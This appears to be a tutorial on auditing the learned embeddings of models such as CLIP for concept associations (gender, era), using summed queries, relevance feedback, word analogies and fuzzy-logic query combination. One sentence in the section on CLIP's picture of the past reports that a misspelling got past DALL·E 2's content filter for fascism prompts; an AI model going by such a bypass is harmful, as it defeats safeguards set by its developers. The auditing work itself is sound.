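# Combining Queries to Probe Concept Associations in the Learned Representations of AI Models

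## How a model's representations can be searched

Many AI models turn a text or an image into a list of numbers before they do anything else with it. Search engines for photo libraries and museum collections also turn the user's phrase into numbers, then return the stored items whose numbers are closest. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a model for unwanted behaviour, can use the same method to look for evidence of which concepts the model associates with one another. The auditor combines phrases and measures how close the combinations come to stored items.

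A typical question is whether a model links a profession to a gender, so that photographs of surgeons lie closer to "man" than to "woman". Another is whether a medical model links a diagnosis to an irrelevant object in the picture, such as a ruler beside a mole. These links can carry over into any search engine or classifier built on the model. Reading the model's code will not reveal them, because they come from training.

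### Encoders, embeddings and latent spaces

The encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's embedding. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for an open model from Google. The software splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, here an ordered list of 512 numbers. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, passes these vectors through 24 layers, which adjust each token's vector based on all the others. The model averages the resulting vectors, so a sentence of any length yields a single vector. It then converts the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to a length of exactly 1. For a picture, an image encoder first produces a sequence of vectors, by default up to 280, which go through the same 24 layers.

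The 768 numbers specify a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the model's latent space, much as three numbers specify a point in a room. Researchers also use the term for the spaces of a model's internal activations, which are the outputs of its intermediate layers. A single coordinate rarely has a meaning that a person could name. Training arranges the points so that similar inputs are close together.

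What counts as similar depends on the training task. In *There Is a Digital Art History*, Impett and Offert (2023) discuss an older type of network that sorts photographs into a fixed set of categories. One such network often confused birds with airplanes, which they attribute to photographers' tendency to catch both against the sky. If two images are neighbours in such a network's latent space, one can conclude little more than that they look alike. Impett and Offert also describe embeddings as compressed representations. This compression limits an audit, because no query can recover details of an image that the encoder has dropped.

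### Measuring how close two embeddings are

Three measures are common. The table defines them and gives their values for two made-up vectors, **a** = (1, 2, 2) and **b** = (4, 0, 3). A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, so **a** has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and **b** has length √(16 + 0 + 9) = 5.

| Measure | Definition | Value for **a** and **b** |
| --- | --- | --- |
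| Dot product | multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results | 1×4 + 2×0 + 2×3 = 10 |
| Cosine similarity | dot product divided by the product of the two lengths | 10 / (3 × 5) ≈ 0.67 |
| Euclidean distance | square root of the sum of the squared differences | √(9 + 4 + 1) ≈ 3.74 |

The dot product grows when the vectors point the same way and also when they get longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points, so a smaller number means a closer match. When both vectors have length 1, as in EmbeddingGemma 2, the dot product and the cosine are equal.

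### From a query to a ranked list

A search compares the user's query with every item in a collection called the corpus, which need not be the data that trained the model. The software runs each item through the encoder once and stores the embeddings. The same model then embeds the query, and the software computes the chosen measure between that embedding and each stored one and sorts the items from closest to farthest. The items at the top are the query's nearest neighbours.

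In an illustrative corpus, three items are at (4, 0, 3), (2, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 4). Their cosine similarities to a query at (1, 2, 2) are 0.67, 0.89 and 0.93, so the search ranks the item at (0, 3, 4) first. The search would return a top result even if every item were a poor match, unless somebody set a minimum score.

Comparing the query with every item becomes slow when the corpus contains many millions of items. Large systems therefore use approximate search, which sorts the stored points into regions beforehand and looks only in the promising ones. Offert and Bell (2023), in *imgs.ai. A Multimodal Search Engine for Digital Art History*, report that a query to their museum search engine, which uses a prebuilt index of this kind, usually takes less than a second. However, approximate search can miss a true neighbour. An auditor with ten thousand images has no reason to accept that risk, because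 an exact comparison at 768 numbers per image takes fewer than eight million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly.

### CLIP and the open-ended query

Searching pictures with words requires texts and images to share one latent space. OpenAI made this practical in 2021 with CLIP, the model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP is a dual-encoder model, with one encoder for images and another for texts. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, and only the finished embeddings are compared. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) describes the same design in text-only models such as SBERT, which compares sentences.

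The training data consisted of 400 million images with the texts that accompanied them, and the task was to predict which caption belongs to which image. At each step CLIP receives a batch of pairs. It embeds all the images and all the captions, and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, including the wrong ones. Training then adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs move together and mismatched pairs move apart. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible like this:

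$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, and $t$ is a positive number that is also adjusted during training. The left-hand fraction compares an image's correct caption with all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction compares a caption's correct image with all the images. Suppose a batch has three pairs, one image has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and of 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two, and $t$ is 10. The left-hand fraction for that image is then $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.67, and training pushes it towards 1.

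The method assumes that the caption of one image does not fit any other image in the batch. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect. For example, a batch may contain two photographs of dogs with captions that fit both, and training then pushes each photograph away from the other's caption.

The text encoder accepts any phrase up to a length limit, so users no longer have to choose from a list of categories. Impett and Offert found that a search for "summer" turns up beaches, pools, people in swimsuits and landscapes in yellow light. Nobody had to label those pictures "summer", and a search phrase doesn't have to name an object. This flexibility matters most to auditors because the encoder assigns a point in the latent space to any concept that fits into a phrase, including concepts that the model's makers never thought of testing. Even a nonsense phrase gets a point,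 so having one doesn't guarantee that the model represents the concept well.

CLIP remains the usual point of reference, but newer models search more accurately. SigLIP (Zhai and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two encoders but changes the training task, so that the model classifies each possible pairing of an image with a text separately as a match or not. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) compares both generations of SigLIP with CLIP on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. A large version of CLIP ranks the right photograph first for 36.5% of captions, and a SigLIP 2 model of similar size does so for 54.7%. Better training has not removed a known flaw of the two-encoder design. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP, like CLIP, still leaves a gap between the regions that images and texts occupy.

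The leading models of 2026 start from a large language model that already handles several kinds of input, and send everything through one network. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that places text, images, audio and video in one space, and reports 62.9% on the COCO test. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that the largest version of its open model scored 77.8 on MMEB-V2, a set of 78 tasks with images, videos and documents, which put it at the top of the leaderboard in January 2026. EmbeddingGemma 2, a far smaller open model, scores 59.0 on the same set. These models can also take mixed input, such as a photograph and a phrase, and return a single embedding, which CLIP cannot do. This is convenient for search but makes auditing harder, because the inputs are combined inside the network, where the process is much harder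 to follow than a sum of two vectors.

### Why an association is always a comparison

If a photograph of a nurse has a cosine of 0.27 with the phrase "a photo of a woman", that number means almost nothing on its own. Adding 0.2 to every cosine in a batch leaves each fraction in CLIP's training formula unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Training therefore rewards the right differences between scores, whatever their general level. SigLIP's training sets the scores against a learned offset, which gives the level some meaning, but only in combination with that offset.

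The typical cosine between unrelated items also varies between models, so a cosine of 0.3 may be unusually high in one model and ordinary in another. Schechter Vera and colleagues cite earlier findings that embeddings often crowd into a narrow cone, where even unrelated items have a high cosine. They trained EmbeddingGemma 2 with a penalty that pushes random pairs towards right angles, partly to make its scores easier to interpret.

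A concept association is a model's tendency to place two concepts, or a concept and a group of items, closer together than in a stated comparison. In another made-up example, photographs of nurses have an average similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a woman" and 0.24 with "a photo of a man". If photographs of empty streets average 0.25 and 0.22, they show the same difference of 0.03, so the auditor has learned nothing about nurses from it.

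An apparent link between a concept and a gender may only reflect a model's general tendency to match images to that gender. Tschannen and colleagues measured how often a model matches images of random objects, such as cars, to "men" rather than "women". One version of SigLIP chose "men" more than 85.5% of the time. An unbiased model would do so half the time, and they call the 35.5-point excess representation bias. An auditor who tested that model on photographs of engineers and found 86% of them closer to "men" might conclude that it links engineering with men, though photographs of cars would have given about the same figure. For SigLIP 2 at the same size and resolution, the bias was 7.3 points. Tschannen and colleagues had filtered its training data to reduce such associations, which probably explains a good part of the drop, but they also changed much else between the two models. Either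 way, a finding about one model is weak evidence about its successor, which needs its own test.

### The model, the corpus and the wording

Even with a proper comparison, the source of a result can remain unclear. The order of a ranked list depends on the model that made the embeddings, the items in the corpus, and the wording of the query. An auditor usually cares about the model, and so has to separate its effect from the effects of the corpus and the query.

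Impett and Offert collected 10,000 Google Street View images of Paris at regular intervals across the city and used CLIP to score each against the phrase "A photo of Paris". Every image is a photo of Paris, so the uneven scores cannot come from some pictures showing the wrong city, which makes the model's contribution easier to see. Scores were highest in the centre, especially around landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and considerably lower towards the edge. Impett and Offert conclude that CLIP's concept of Paris is one of monuments and grand boulevards, and they connect this with the pictures of Paris that circulate online.

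The collection being searched affects the results, noticeably so when it lacks what the query asks for. The Museum of Modern Art in New York does not own *Las Meninas*, in which Velázquez painted himself looking out from behind his canvas. A CLIP search of its collection for "Las Meninas" returned a print by Richard Hamilton that fills Velázquez's composition with figures from Picasso, along with two photographs that play on who is looking at whom. Impett and Offert take this as a sign of the model's conceptual depth. They may be right, but Hamilton's print has "Meninas" in its title, and CLIP's training data could have contained a reproduction with that word in the caption. OpenAI has not published the data, so the ranking alone cannot show which explanation is correct. The works a museum does own can also mislead. In a sample of 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago, most of the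 painted nudes are women, and unclothed men appear mainly in sculpture or alongside women. If a search for "nude" in that sample returns women, the cause could be either CLIP or the museum's collection.

A query's wording can change the results, even if the only change is to put a word in a phrase like "A photo of a…". Radford and colleagues point to words with more than one meaning, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine, and "boxer", which can be a dog or an athlete. Without context, the text encoder has no basis for choosing between them. The search for "rhythm" at the Museum of Modern Art returned sheet music and audio equipment, but also images that merely contained letters of the word. *Seeing Through Words* (2026) controls the quality of the retrieved images by rewriting only the text query, leaving CLIP-like models unchanged. EmbeddingGemma 2, a newer model, expects a short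 prefix that names the task. It encodes the prefix together with the query, so the same phrase can be mapped to different points under different prefixes.

The remedy is to vary one of the three while holding the others fixed. If surgeons stay closer to "man" across several collections of photographs and a dozen paraphrases, the model is the most likely source. Radford and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested CLIP on photographs of Members of Congress with a list of occupations as labels. CLIP attached different labels to men and women, but the differences changed with the set of labels and the minimum score for a label to count. The testers chose both, so an auditor who reports a link between a profession and a gender also has to report the label set and minimum score.

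## Adding and subtracting query vectors

The neighbours of a single query often have little in common. *Concept Retrieval* (Nizan, Shrout and Tal, 2025) notes that each neighbour of a picture usually shares at least one concept with it, but that two neighbours may share different ones. In the paper's example, the neighbours of an astronaut picture include other astronauts, people with backpacks, sunsets and cartoons. An auditor cannot tell from a plain ranked list which of these concepts put an item there.

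Nizan and colleagues separate the concepts automatically. Their software gathers a large neighbourhood of pictures around the query and looks for one whose similarities to the rest split clearly into high and low. It treats the high-similarity group, which must include the query, as sharing a concept. The software then finds the main directions in which that group's embeddings vary, keeps only the part of the query's embedding that lies along them, and searches again with that part. Before looking for the next concept, it subtracts the first one from the embeddings of the pictures that match it best, to avoid finding the same group twice.

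In a user study, 32 people looked at sets of pictures that the method had retrieved for seven photographs, and 95% recognised a common concept within the sets. When the participants then saw the original photograph, 79% found the concept fully or partly in it. With a random photograph in its place, the figure was 33%, which is the baseline for the 79%. The method's main drawback for an audit is that the user cannot choose which concepts it extracts. An auditor interested in a particular pair of concepts, such as a profession and a gender, has to put both into the query. The simplest way is to add and subtract vectors.

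### A session in imgs.ai

The museum search engine imgs.ai, which Offert and Bell opened to the public in 2020, lets a user combine queries by clicking on pictures. The user first chooses a collection, then one of four network options and a distance measure. One option compares raw colours, so it finds pictures with similar palettes, and another compares body poses. VGG19, an older photograph classifier, mostly picks up style in artworks. CLIP is the only option that accepts text.

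The screen shows the query in the top panel and the results in the one below. The user can upload a picture, type a phrase or pick something from a random selection. The user can then add any result to the query as a positive or negative example and search again, which Offert and Bell call "re-search". In one session, Offert and Bell searched the Museum of Modern Art's collection for "a photograph by August Sander", the German portrait photographer, and added a result that showed two people. The new results were all group portraits by Sander, although the search used no catalogue data. The user can also switch to another museum partway through, which is a quick way to vary the corpus while keeping the same model and query.

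A second search helps most when the first results mix several meanings. Impett and Offert report that the search for "rhythm" returned sheet music, album covers, pictures that resemble sound waves and prints with regular patterns. A user who marks two of the prints as positive and a page of sheet music as negative should get more pictures with a visual rhythm. After the search for "Las Meninas", an auditor could search again with only the two photographs about people looking as positive examples, leaving out the print that copies the composition. However, a photograph's embedding also represents its format, period and setting, and all of that goes into the sum. If the new results included many street scenes from mid-century Paris, the auditor could learn little from them about the theme of looking.

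For text searches, imgs.ai can draw a heatmap over a result to show which regions contributed most to the match. After a search for "man with turban" in the Rijksmuseum's collection, the heatmap for a Rembrandt portrait was strongest on the headgear. The heatmap takes one click and can reveal when a match comes from the background.

### The formula and its origin

Offert and Bell explain that negative examples work by vector arithmetic, without giving a formula. The usual form is a weighted sum of the positive vectors minus a weighted sum of the negative ones:

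$$q=\sum_i w_i\,p_i-\sum_j v_j\,n_j$$

Here $p_i$ and $n_j$ are the embeddings of the positive and negative examples, and $w_i$ and $v_j$ are positive weights. With CLIP, the examples can include both texts and images. *iART* (2021), which describes another search engine for art history, gives the example of a picture of Saint Sebastian together with the word "crucifixion".

The idea is about half a century old. Relevance feedback is a method in which users mark search results as relevant or not and the software adjusts the query to match. A textbook from Cambridge University Press (2008) traces the best-known version, Rocchio's algorithm, to Gerard Salton's SMART system for searching documents, around 1970. The algorithm moves the query towards the average of the relevant documents and away from the average of the irrelevant ones:

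$$q_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,q_0+\frac{\beta}{|R|}\sum_{d\in R}d-\frac{\gamma}{|N|}\sum_{d\in N}d$$

In the formula, $q_0$ is the original query, $R$ and $N$ are the sets of relevant and irrelevant documents, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. For example, if the query is at (1, 2), the relevant documents are at (3, 2) and (1, 4), and the irrelevant document is at (4, 0), then the relevant documents average (2, 3). With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the new query is (1, 2) + (1, 1.5) − (1, 0) = (1, 3.5). Because the formula averages each set, ten relevant documents do not outweigh one irrelevant document merely by their number.

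According to the textbook, positive feedback is much more valuable than negative feedback, so most systems make $\gamma$ smaller than $\beta$, and many set $\gamma$ to zero. Positive feedback is likely more valuable because relevant documents resemble one another, while irrelevant ones can differ from the query in any direction, so their average has no meaningful direction. One variant subtracts only the highest-ranked irrelevant document, and some studies found that it performed most consistently.

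In the older systems, each coordinate was the weight of one word, and Rocchio's algorithm set a coordinate to zero if a subtraction made it negative. Embeddings lack this safeguard because negative coordinates are normal in them, so a subtraction can push the query into a region that has no sensible meaning.

Searchers can use the same feedback without moving the query. *Revisiting Relevance Feedback for CLIP-based Interactive Image Retrieval* (2024) trains a simple classifier on the user's marks to predict from each image's CLIP embedding whether the user would want that image. CLIP itself needs no further training, and the paper reports surprisingly accurate retrieval.

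*Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2026) notes that repeated rounds of feedback produce a query personalised to the user. This is useful for searching, but an auditor who keeps marking the results that fit a suspicion will end up with a list that fits it, whatever associations the model has learned. Choosing the positive and negative examples before looking at any results is safer.

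### What a sum of queries measures

Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of two queries and $x$ that of an item, all of length 1. The cosine similarity between the summed query and the item is

$$\cos(a+b,\,x)=\frac{(a+b)\cdot x}{\lVert a+b\rVert}=\frac{a\cdot x+b\cdot x}{\lVert a+b\rVert}=\frac{\cos(a,x)+\cos(b,x)}{\lVert a+b\rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every item, so it does not affect the order. A summed query therefore gives the same ranking an auditor would get by running the two searches separately and adding each item's similarity scores. The same reasoning applies when queries are weighted or subtracted.

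An item can score high on this sum without matching both concepts well. In an illustrative search for "surgeon" plus "woman", a photograph of a male surgeon scores 0.34 for "surgeon" and 0.16 for "woman", for a total of 0.50. A photograph of a female surgeon, in which the surgical setting is less obvious, scores 0.24 for each, for a total of 0.48. The photograph of the man ranks first because its strong match to "surgeon" offsets its weak match to "woman". Finding men at the top of this list does not by itself show an auditor that the model cannot connect women with surgery, since the model correctly gives the photograph of the woman the higher score for "woman".

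Each concept's influence on the combined ranking depends on its weight and on how much its scores vary across the corpus. Suppose two queries have equal weight, but the scores for "surgeon" run from 0.15 to 0.35 and those for "woman" only from 0.20 to 0.24. The ranking will mostly follow "surgeon". If every picture in the collection shows a woman, adding "woman" to the query may hardly change the order. An auditor should therefore report both separate scores for each item alongside the combined one.

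### What a difference of queries measures

Subtracting $b$ from $a$ ranks items by $\cos(a,x)-\cos(b,x)$. An item can score high by matching the wanted concept well or by matching the unwanted one badly. Irrelevant pictures tend to match the unwanted concept badly, so they can rank high.

In another illustrative example, an auditor searches for surgeons without the concept "man" by subtracting the "man" query vector from the "surgeon" query vector. A photograph of a surgeon scores 0.30 for "surgeon" and 0.28 for "man", a difference of 0.02. A photograph of a fruit bowl scores 0.18 and 0.10, a difference of 0.08, so it ranks above the surgeon. If the second photograph showed an empty kitchen instead, the auditor might mistake its higher rank for a finding about gender.

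A smaller weight on the unwanted concept reduces the problem. With a weight of 0.5, the surgeon scores 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 and the fruit bowl 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13, so the surgeon is ahead again. In this example the order flips at a weight of two thirds, but the right value varies between pairs of items. Orthogonal negation, which the next section explains, instead derives the weight from the angle between the two queries. A cruder remedy is to discard all items below a minimum score for "surgeon" before subtracting.

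### Word analogies

The most famous use of this arithmetic comes from older language models that assign one fixed vector to each word. Mikolov and colleagues proposed in 2013 to test such models with analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to…", the software computes king − man + woman and returns the word whose vector is closest to the result. The expected answer is "queen". In general, for the analogy "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to…", the software looks for the word $x$ with the highest value of

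$$\cos(x,\,a^*-a+b)$$

For vectors of length 1, this is the same as ranking words by $\cos(x,a^*)-\cos(x,a)+\cos(x,b)$. Levy and Goldberg pointed this out in 2014 and proposed to multiply and divide the similarities instead:

$$\frac{\cos(x,a^*)\,\cos(x,b)}{\cos(x,a)}$$

Multiplication favours items that match both concepts. In the surgeon example, the man's scores multiply to 0.34 × 0.16 = 0.054 and the woman's to 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.058, so the woman now comes first. Replacing subtraction with division, however, still ranks the fruit bowl (0.18 / 0.10 = 1.8) above the surgeon (0.30 / 0.28 = 1.07). Multiplication also needs positive scores, because two negative cosines have a positive product. One way to ensure this is to replace each cosine $c$ with $(c+1)/2$, but this puts the man first again, with 0.389 against 0.384. Auditors who use the multiplicative rule should therefore state which scores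 they used.

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) tested whether correct answers to analogies show that a model represents a relation, such as that between a man and a king, as a consistent direction in the latent space. The test used nearly 20,000 analogies in 14 categories. Most studies exclude the three input words from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed these words, the closest word was the last input ("woman" in king − man + woman) in 93% of cases and the first input ("king") in another 5%.

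Even with this rule, part of the method's success had little to do with the direction. In one set of word vectors, the additive method solved 60% of the analogies, while a baseline that ignored the first pair of words and returned the nearest neighbour of $b$ solved 24%. For plurals, however, the baseline solved 70%, because a plural such as "bananas" tends to be close to its singular. Moving in the opposite direction, away from the plural, still gave the right answer for 45% of the plurals.

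Linzen also reversed the analogies. A consistent offset between cities and states should work in both directions, but accuracy for American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. Linzen suggests that this is because many cities belong to the same state, so no single offset can fit them all. According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), the central problem is that offsets differ too much between word pairs to support the arithmetic. In Linzen's tests, the multiplicative rule raised accuracy by an average of only 3 percentage points over the additive one.

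Excluding the input words from the possible answers is especially harmful when the analogy is used to test for bias. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) credits Linzen, Schluter, and Nissim and colleagues with drawing attention to this rule, and warns that it greatly improves scores but may bias the results. If an auditor asks "man is to doctor as woman is to…", the rule prevents the software from answering "doctor", even if that is the closest word. The software might return "nurse" instead, and the auditor might report a stereotype that the rule helped to produce. An auditor can easily avoid this by running the analogy without the rule and publishing the full ranking, including the input words.

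### When phrases split into parts

Word analogies depend on meanings being additive. CLIP's text encoder processes a whole phrase at once, so each word can change the effect of the others, and the vector for "green house" may not equal the sum of the vectors for "green" and "house". *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) shows when such a sum is valid.

Take all combinations of a few colours and a few objects, such as "a blue bike" and "a red house". The embeddings split into additive parts if each one has the form

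$$u(\text{colour},\text{object})=u_0+u_{\text{colour}}+u_{\text{object}}$$

where $u_0$ is the average of all the embeddings. This holds exactly when the step from "blue" to "red" is the same vector for bikes as for houses, which is the consistency that Linzen found wanting in single words. Trager and colleagues call $u_{\text{colour}}$ and $u_{\text{object}}$ ideal words. To get the ideal word for "green", one averages the embeddings of all the green things on the list and subtracts $u_0$. If the embeddings do not split perfectly, this procedure still gives the closest additive approximation.

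They also prove what the split means for the model's predictions. CLIP's training formula turns similarities into probabilities by exponentiation, so for an image with embedding $v$,

$$p(\text{colour},\text{object}\mid\text{image})\;\propto\;e^{u_0\cdot v}\;e^{u_{\text{colour}}\cdot v}\;e^{u_{\text{object}}\cdot v}$$

The sum of vectors has become a product with one factor for the colour and one for the object, so colour and object are independent for any given image. Knowing which object the caption names does not change the probabilities for the colour. The converse is also true, provided the image embeddings cover all directions of the space. A weaker condition is enough for many uses. If the most likely colour for an image is the same whichever object one assumes, and the most likely object is the same whichever colour one assumes, the ideal words predict the same best label as the full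 phrases.

When Trager and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" interfered with the meaning of "green". They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and gave the generator the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house". It produced houses that were green in colour.

Averaging over many phrases therefore gives cleaner component vectors than embedding the single words. Trager and colleagues measured the difference with CLIP on two sets of photographs, one of objects in various states and one of shoes. The table gives the share of photographs for which CLIP classified both the attribute and the object correctly.

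| Text embeddings | Objects in various states | Shoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full phrase for every pair | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| One ordinary phrase for each attribute and each object | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Ideal words did better than ordinary phrases on both sets, but worse than the full phrases on the shoes. All the scores are low, partly because the first set has 28,175 possible pairs. The ideal words cover these pairs with only 360 vectors.

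Adding "surgeon" and "woman" is a faithful substitute for "a female surgeon" only if the model treats profession and gender as independent for a given image. This is a problem for audits, because a departure from independence may be exactly what the auditor is looking for. An auditor can test for this by embedding the full phrases for a range of professions and both genders, computing the ideal words, and measuring how far each phrase lies from its additive approximation. If "a female surgeon" lies much farther from its approximation than the other phrases do from theirs, the model's representation of that combination includes something that a summed query will miss.

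Averaging embeddings can also remove a concept from a query. In a test where CLIP classified celebrity portraits by blond or dark hair, its accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender was 14.9 points below its average. Trager and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each hair colour over prompts that named different genders, which shrank the gap to 1.6 points. On photographs of land birds and water birds, where the background is a misleading cue, the same method only reduced the gap from 39.1 to 23.3 points. An averaged embedding is useful as a gender-neutral query, but an auditor should check whether the averaging has removed the association with gender.

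Combining images with text needs more care, because CLIP places them in separate regions of the space. Trager and colleagues searched for particular garments in new settings, using five example photographs of each garment and a sentence about the setting. They scored each method by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct image, so 100% would mean that the correct image always ranked first. The sentence alone scored 17.6%, and averaging it with the example photographs scored 21.7%. The score rose to 37.0% when they instead took the average vector for photographs of the garment, subtracted the average for its general type, such as all shirts, and added the result to the sentence's vector. Subtracting one image average from another cancels what all images have in common, including what separates them from text. An auditor who adds a photograph to a phrase should therefore also subtract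 a matching image average.

Recent work offers alternatives to adding whole vectors. Nizan and colleagues remove only the part of an embedding that lies along a concept's main directions, and other researchers replace the sum with a decomposition along curved paths, which a later section covers. Some 2026 embedding models accept a photograph and a phrase as one input, which gives auditors another way to check a sum. If the model's embedding of the pair retrieves very different items than the sum of the two separate embeddings does, the sum has lost something or introduced something new.

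### CLIP's picture of the past

Offert (2023), in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, used imgs.ai to study how CLIP represents history. Without access to the training data, Offert examined the model through another collection, an approach the paper calls "attribution by proxy". A search of the Museum of Modern Art's collection for "images of the Holocaust" returned photographs by the U.S. Army Signal Corps, which helped document the German atrocities. It also returned pictures with no historical connection to the Holocaust, including volcanic lava (1980), a collage of stamps (1963) and several pairs of shoes (1995). Offert argues that all of them could fit the visual language in which people remember the Holocaust, and that CLIP has learned this language, including its metaphors.

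Offert reports that every result was a black-and-white photograph and concludes, in deliberately polemical terms, that for CLIP the recent past is literally black and white and the distant past is made of marble. The searches address only the first half of that claim, since the essay offers no comparable search for marble. Even the first half needs a baseline, because a museum of modern art owns many black-and-white photographs. If 80% of a collection's photographs were black and white, ten chosen at random would all be black and white about 11% of the time. The pictures of lava and shoes are the strongest evidence, because colour film was common by 1980 and neither picture has anything to do with the period.

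Offert found a similar pattern in image generators. DALL·E 2, an OpenAI model from 2022 that relies heavily on CLIP embeddings, blocked prompts about fascism, but a misspelling got around the filter. Given a prompt for a colour photograph of a fascist parade in 1935, it produced an image with the muted tones and strong reds of early Kodachrome slides, though the prompt did not mention any film stock. Offert could hardly remove the period look in either DALL·E 2 or Stable Diffusion without adding many keywords. Offert concludes that these models associate each era with its media, and therefore show fascism only as something safely in the past. However, the generators also have their own training, so their output is indirect evidence about CLIP, and Offert reports examples rather than counts.

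For a sharper test, an auditor could average the embeddings of "a black-and-white photograph of the Holocaust" and "a colour photograph of the Holocaust" and search with the result. If the phrases split into additive parts, the two formats carry equal weight in the query. The auditor would then compare the share of black-and-white pictures among the top results with their share of all the museum's photographs, and repeat the search with a subject from the same years but unconnected to the war, such as a wedding in 1940. If black-and-white pictures made up a far larger share of both lists than of the collection, CLIP would seem to link the format with the period in general, as Offert claims. If this happened only in the first list, the link would be with the Holocaust and the photographs that documented it.

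## Combining queries with AND, OR and NOT

A summed query adds up an item's scores for each concept, so a strong match to "surgeon" can make up for a weak match to "woman". An auditor who wants pictures that match both concepts needs a stricter rule and can apply it in three ways. The auditor can write the logic into the phrase, as in "a surgeon who is a woman", and rely on the text encoder to interpret it. Alternatively, the software can compute one new query vector from the vectors for "surgeon" and "woman", or run the two searches separately and then combine each item's scores.

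A query written as a phrase works only if the encoder has learned what "and" and "not" do to a sentence. A single query vector can only rank items by how far they lie in one direction. Combining the scores from separate searches avoids both problems and leaves each score visible, so it is the easiest method to check. However, it needs scores that are comparable between searches, and they often aren't.

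### Rules for combining scores

The usual rules come from fuzzy logic, an extension of ordinary logic to statements that are partly true. An item's score for a concept stands for the degree to which the item matches it. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are an item's scores for two concepts, the rules are

$$\text{AND: }\min(s_A,s_B)\ \text{ or }\ s_A\,s_B\qquad\quad\text{OR: }\max(s_A,s_B)\qquad\quad\text{NOT: }1-s_A$$

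The table shows them applied to the two illustrative photographs from the previous section. The first number in each pair is the score for "surgeon" and the second is for "woman".

| Rule | Male surgeon (0.34, 0.16) | Female surgeon (0.24, 0.24) | Ranks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.48 | Male surgeon |
| Product (AND) | 0.054 | 0.058 | Female surgeon |
| Minimum (AND) | 0.16 | 0.24 | Female surgeon |
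| Maximum (OR) | 0.34 | 0.24 | Male surgeon |

Replacing the sum with either version of AND reverses the order, although the model and the photographs are the same. Taking the minimum is the strictest rule because it counts only the weaker match. The man's photograph rightly comes first under OR, since a strong match to one concept is enough.

Faltings, Wei and Bao (2025) tested such rules on text search in *Enhancing Retrieval Systems with Inference-Time Logical Reasoning*. A language model rewrites the user's question as a logical expression. For example, a question about the benefits of vitamin D other than for bone health becomes "Vitamin D Benefits" AND NOT "Bone Health". The system then embeds each term separately and combines the cosines. For the main test, they used all 32 ways of joining three terms with AND, OR and NOT, and had a language model write a few matching and non-matching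 documents for each query. They scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the relevant documents come first. Because each query had so few documents, random scores already gave about 0.7.

Using the product for AND and a sum for OR reached 0.97, compared with 0.86 for the textbook minimum and maximum. The likely reason is how the minimum interacts with NOT. If all cosines lie between 0.1 and 0.4, then one minus a cosine lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the minimum of "surgeon" and NOT "man" is always the score for "surgeon" and the negation has no effect. With the product, the negation still changes the score. In the earlier example, a surgeon scored 0.30 for "surgeon" and 0.28 for "man", and a fruit bowl scored 0.18 and 0.10. The product gives the surgeon 0.30 × 0.72 = 0.216 and the fruit bowl 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162, so the surgeon now ranks above the fruit bowl, which won under plain subtraction.

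Faltings and colleagues also got 0.97 when they used a sum for AND. For "surgeon" AND NOT "man", that rule gives $s_A+1-s_B$, which ranks items exactly as subtracting the two vectors does, so the result seems to support vector arithmetic. But the test was very unlikely to expose the fruit-bowl problem, because the software searched only documents written for the query, whereas most items in a real collection are as unrelated to the query as the fruit bowl.

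The next experiments used existing collections, again with questions and relevance judgements from a language model. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, feeding the whole question to the encoder scored 0.81 when the question contained no negation, slightly better than the 0.76 from combining separate scores. With three negations, feeding in the whole question scored 0.36 and combining separate scores scored 0.73. So the encoder by itself handled "and" and "or" reasonably well but "not" badly.

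### Scores on different scales

The minimum and the product both treat 0.24 for "woman" as being as good a match as 0.24 for "surgeon", but training doesn't guarantee this. Faltings and colleagues noticed that some terms generally score higher than others, which biases an AND query towards those terms, and they found no simple way to correct it.

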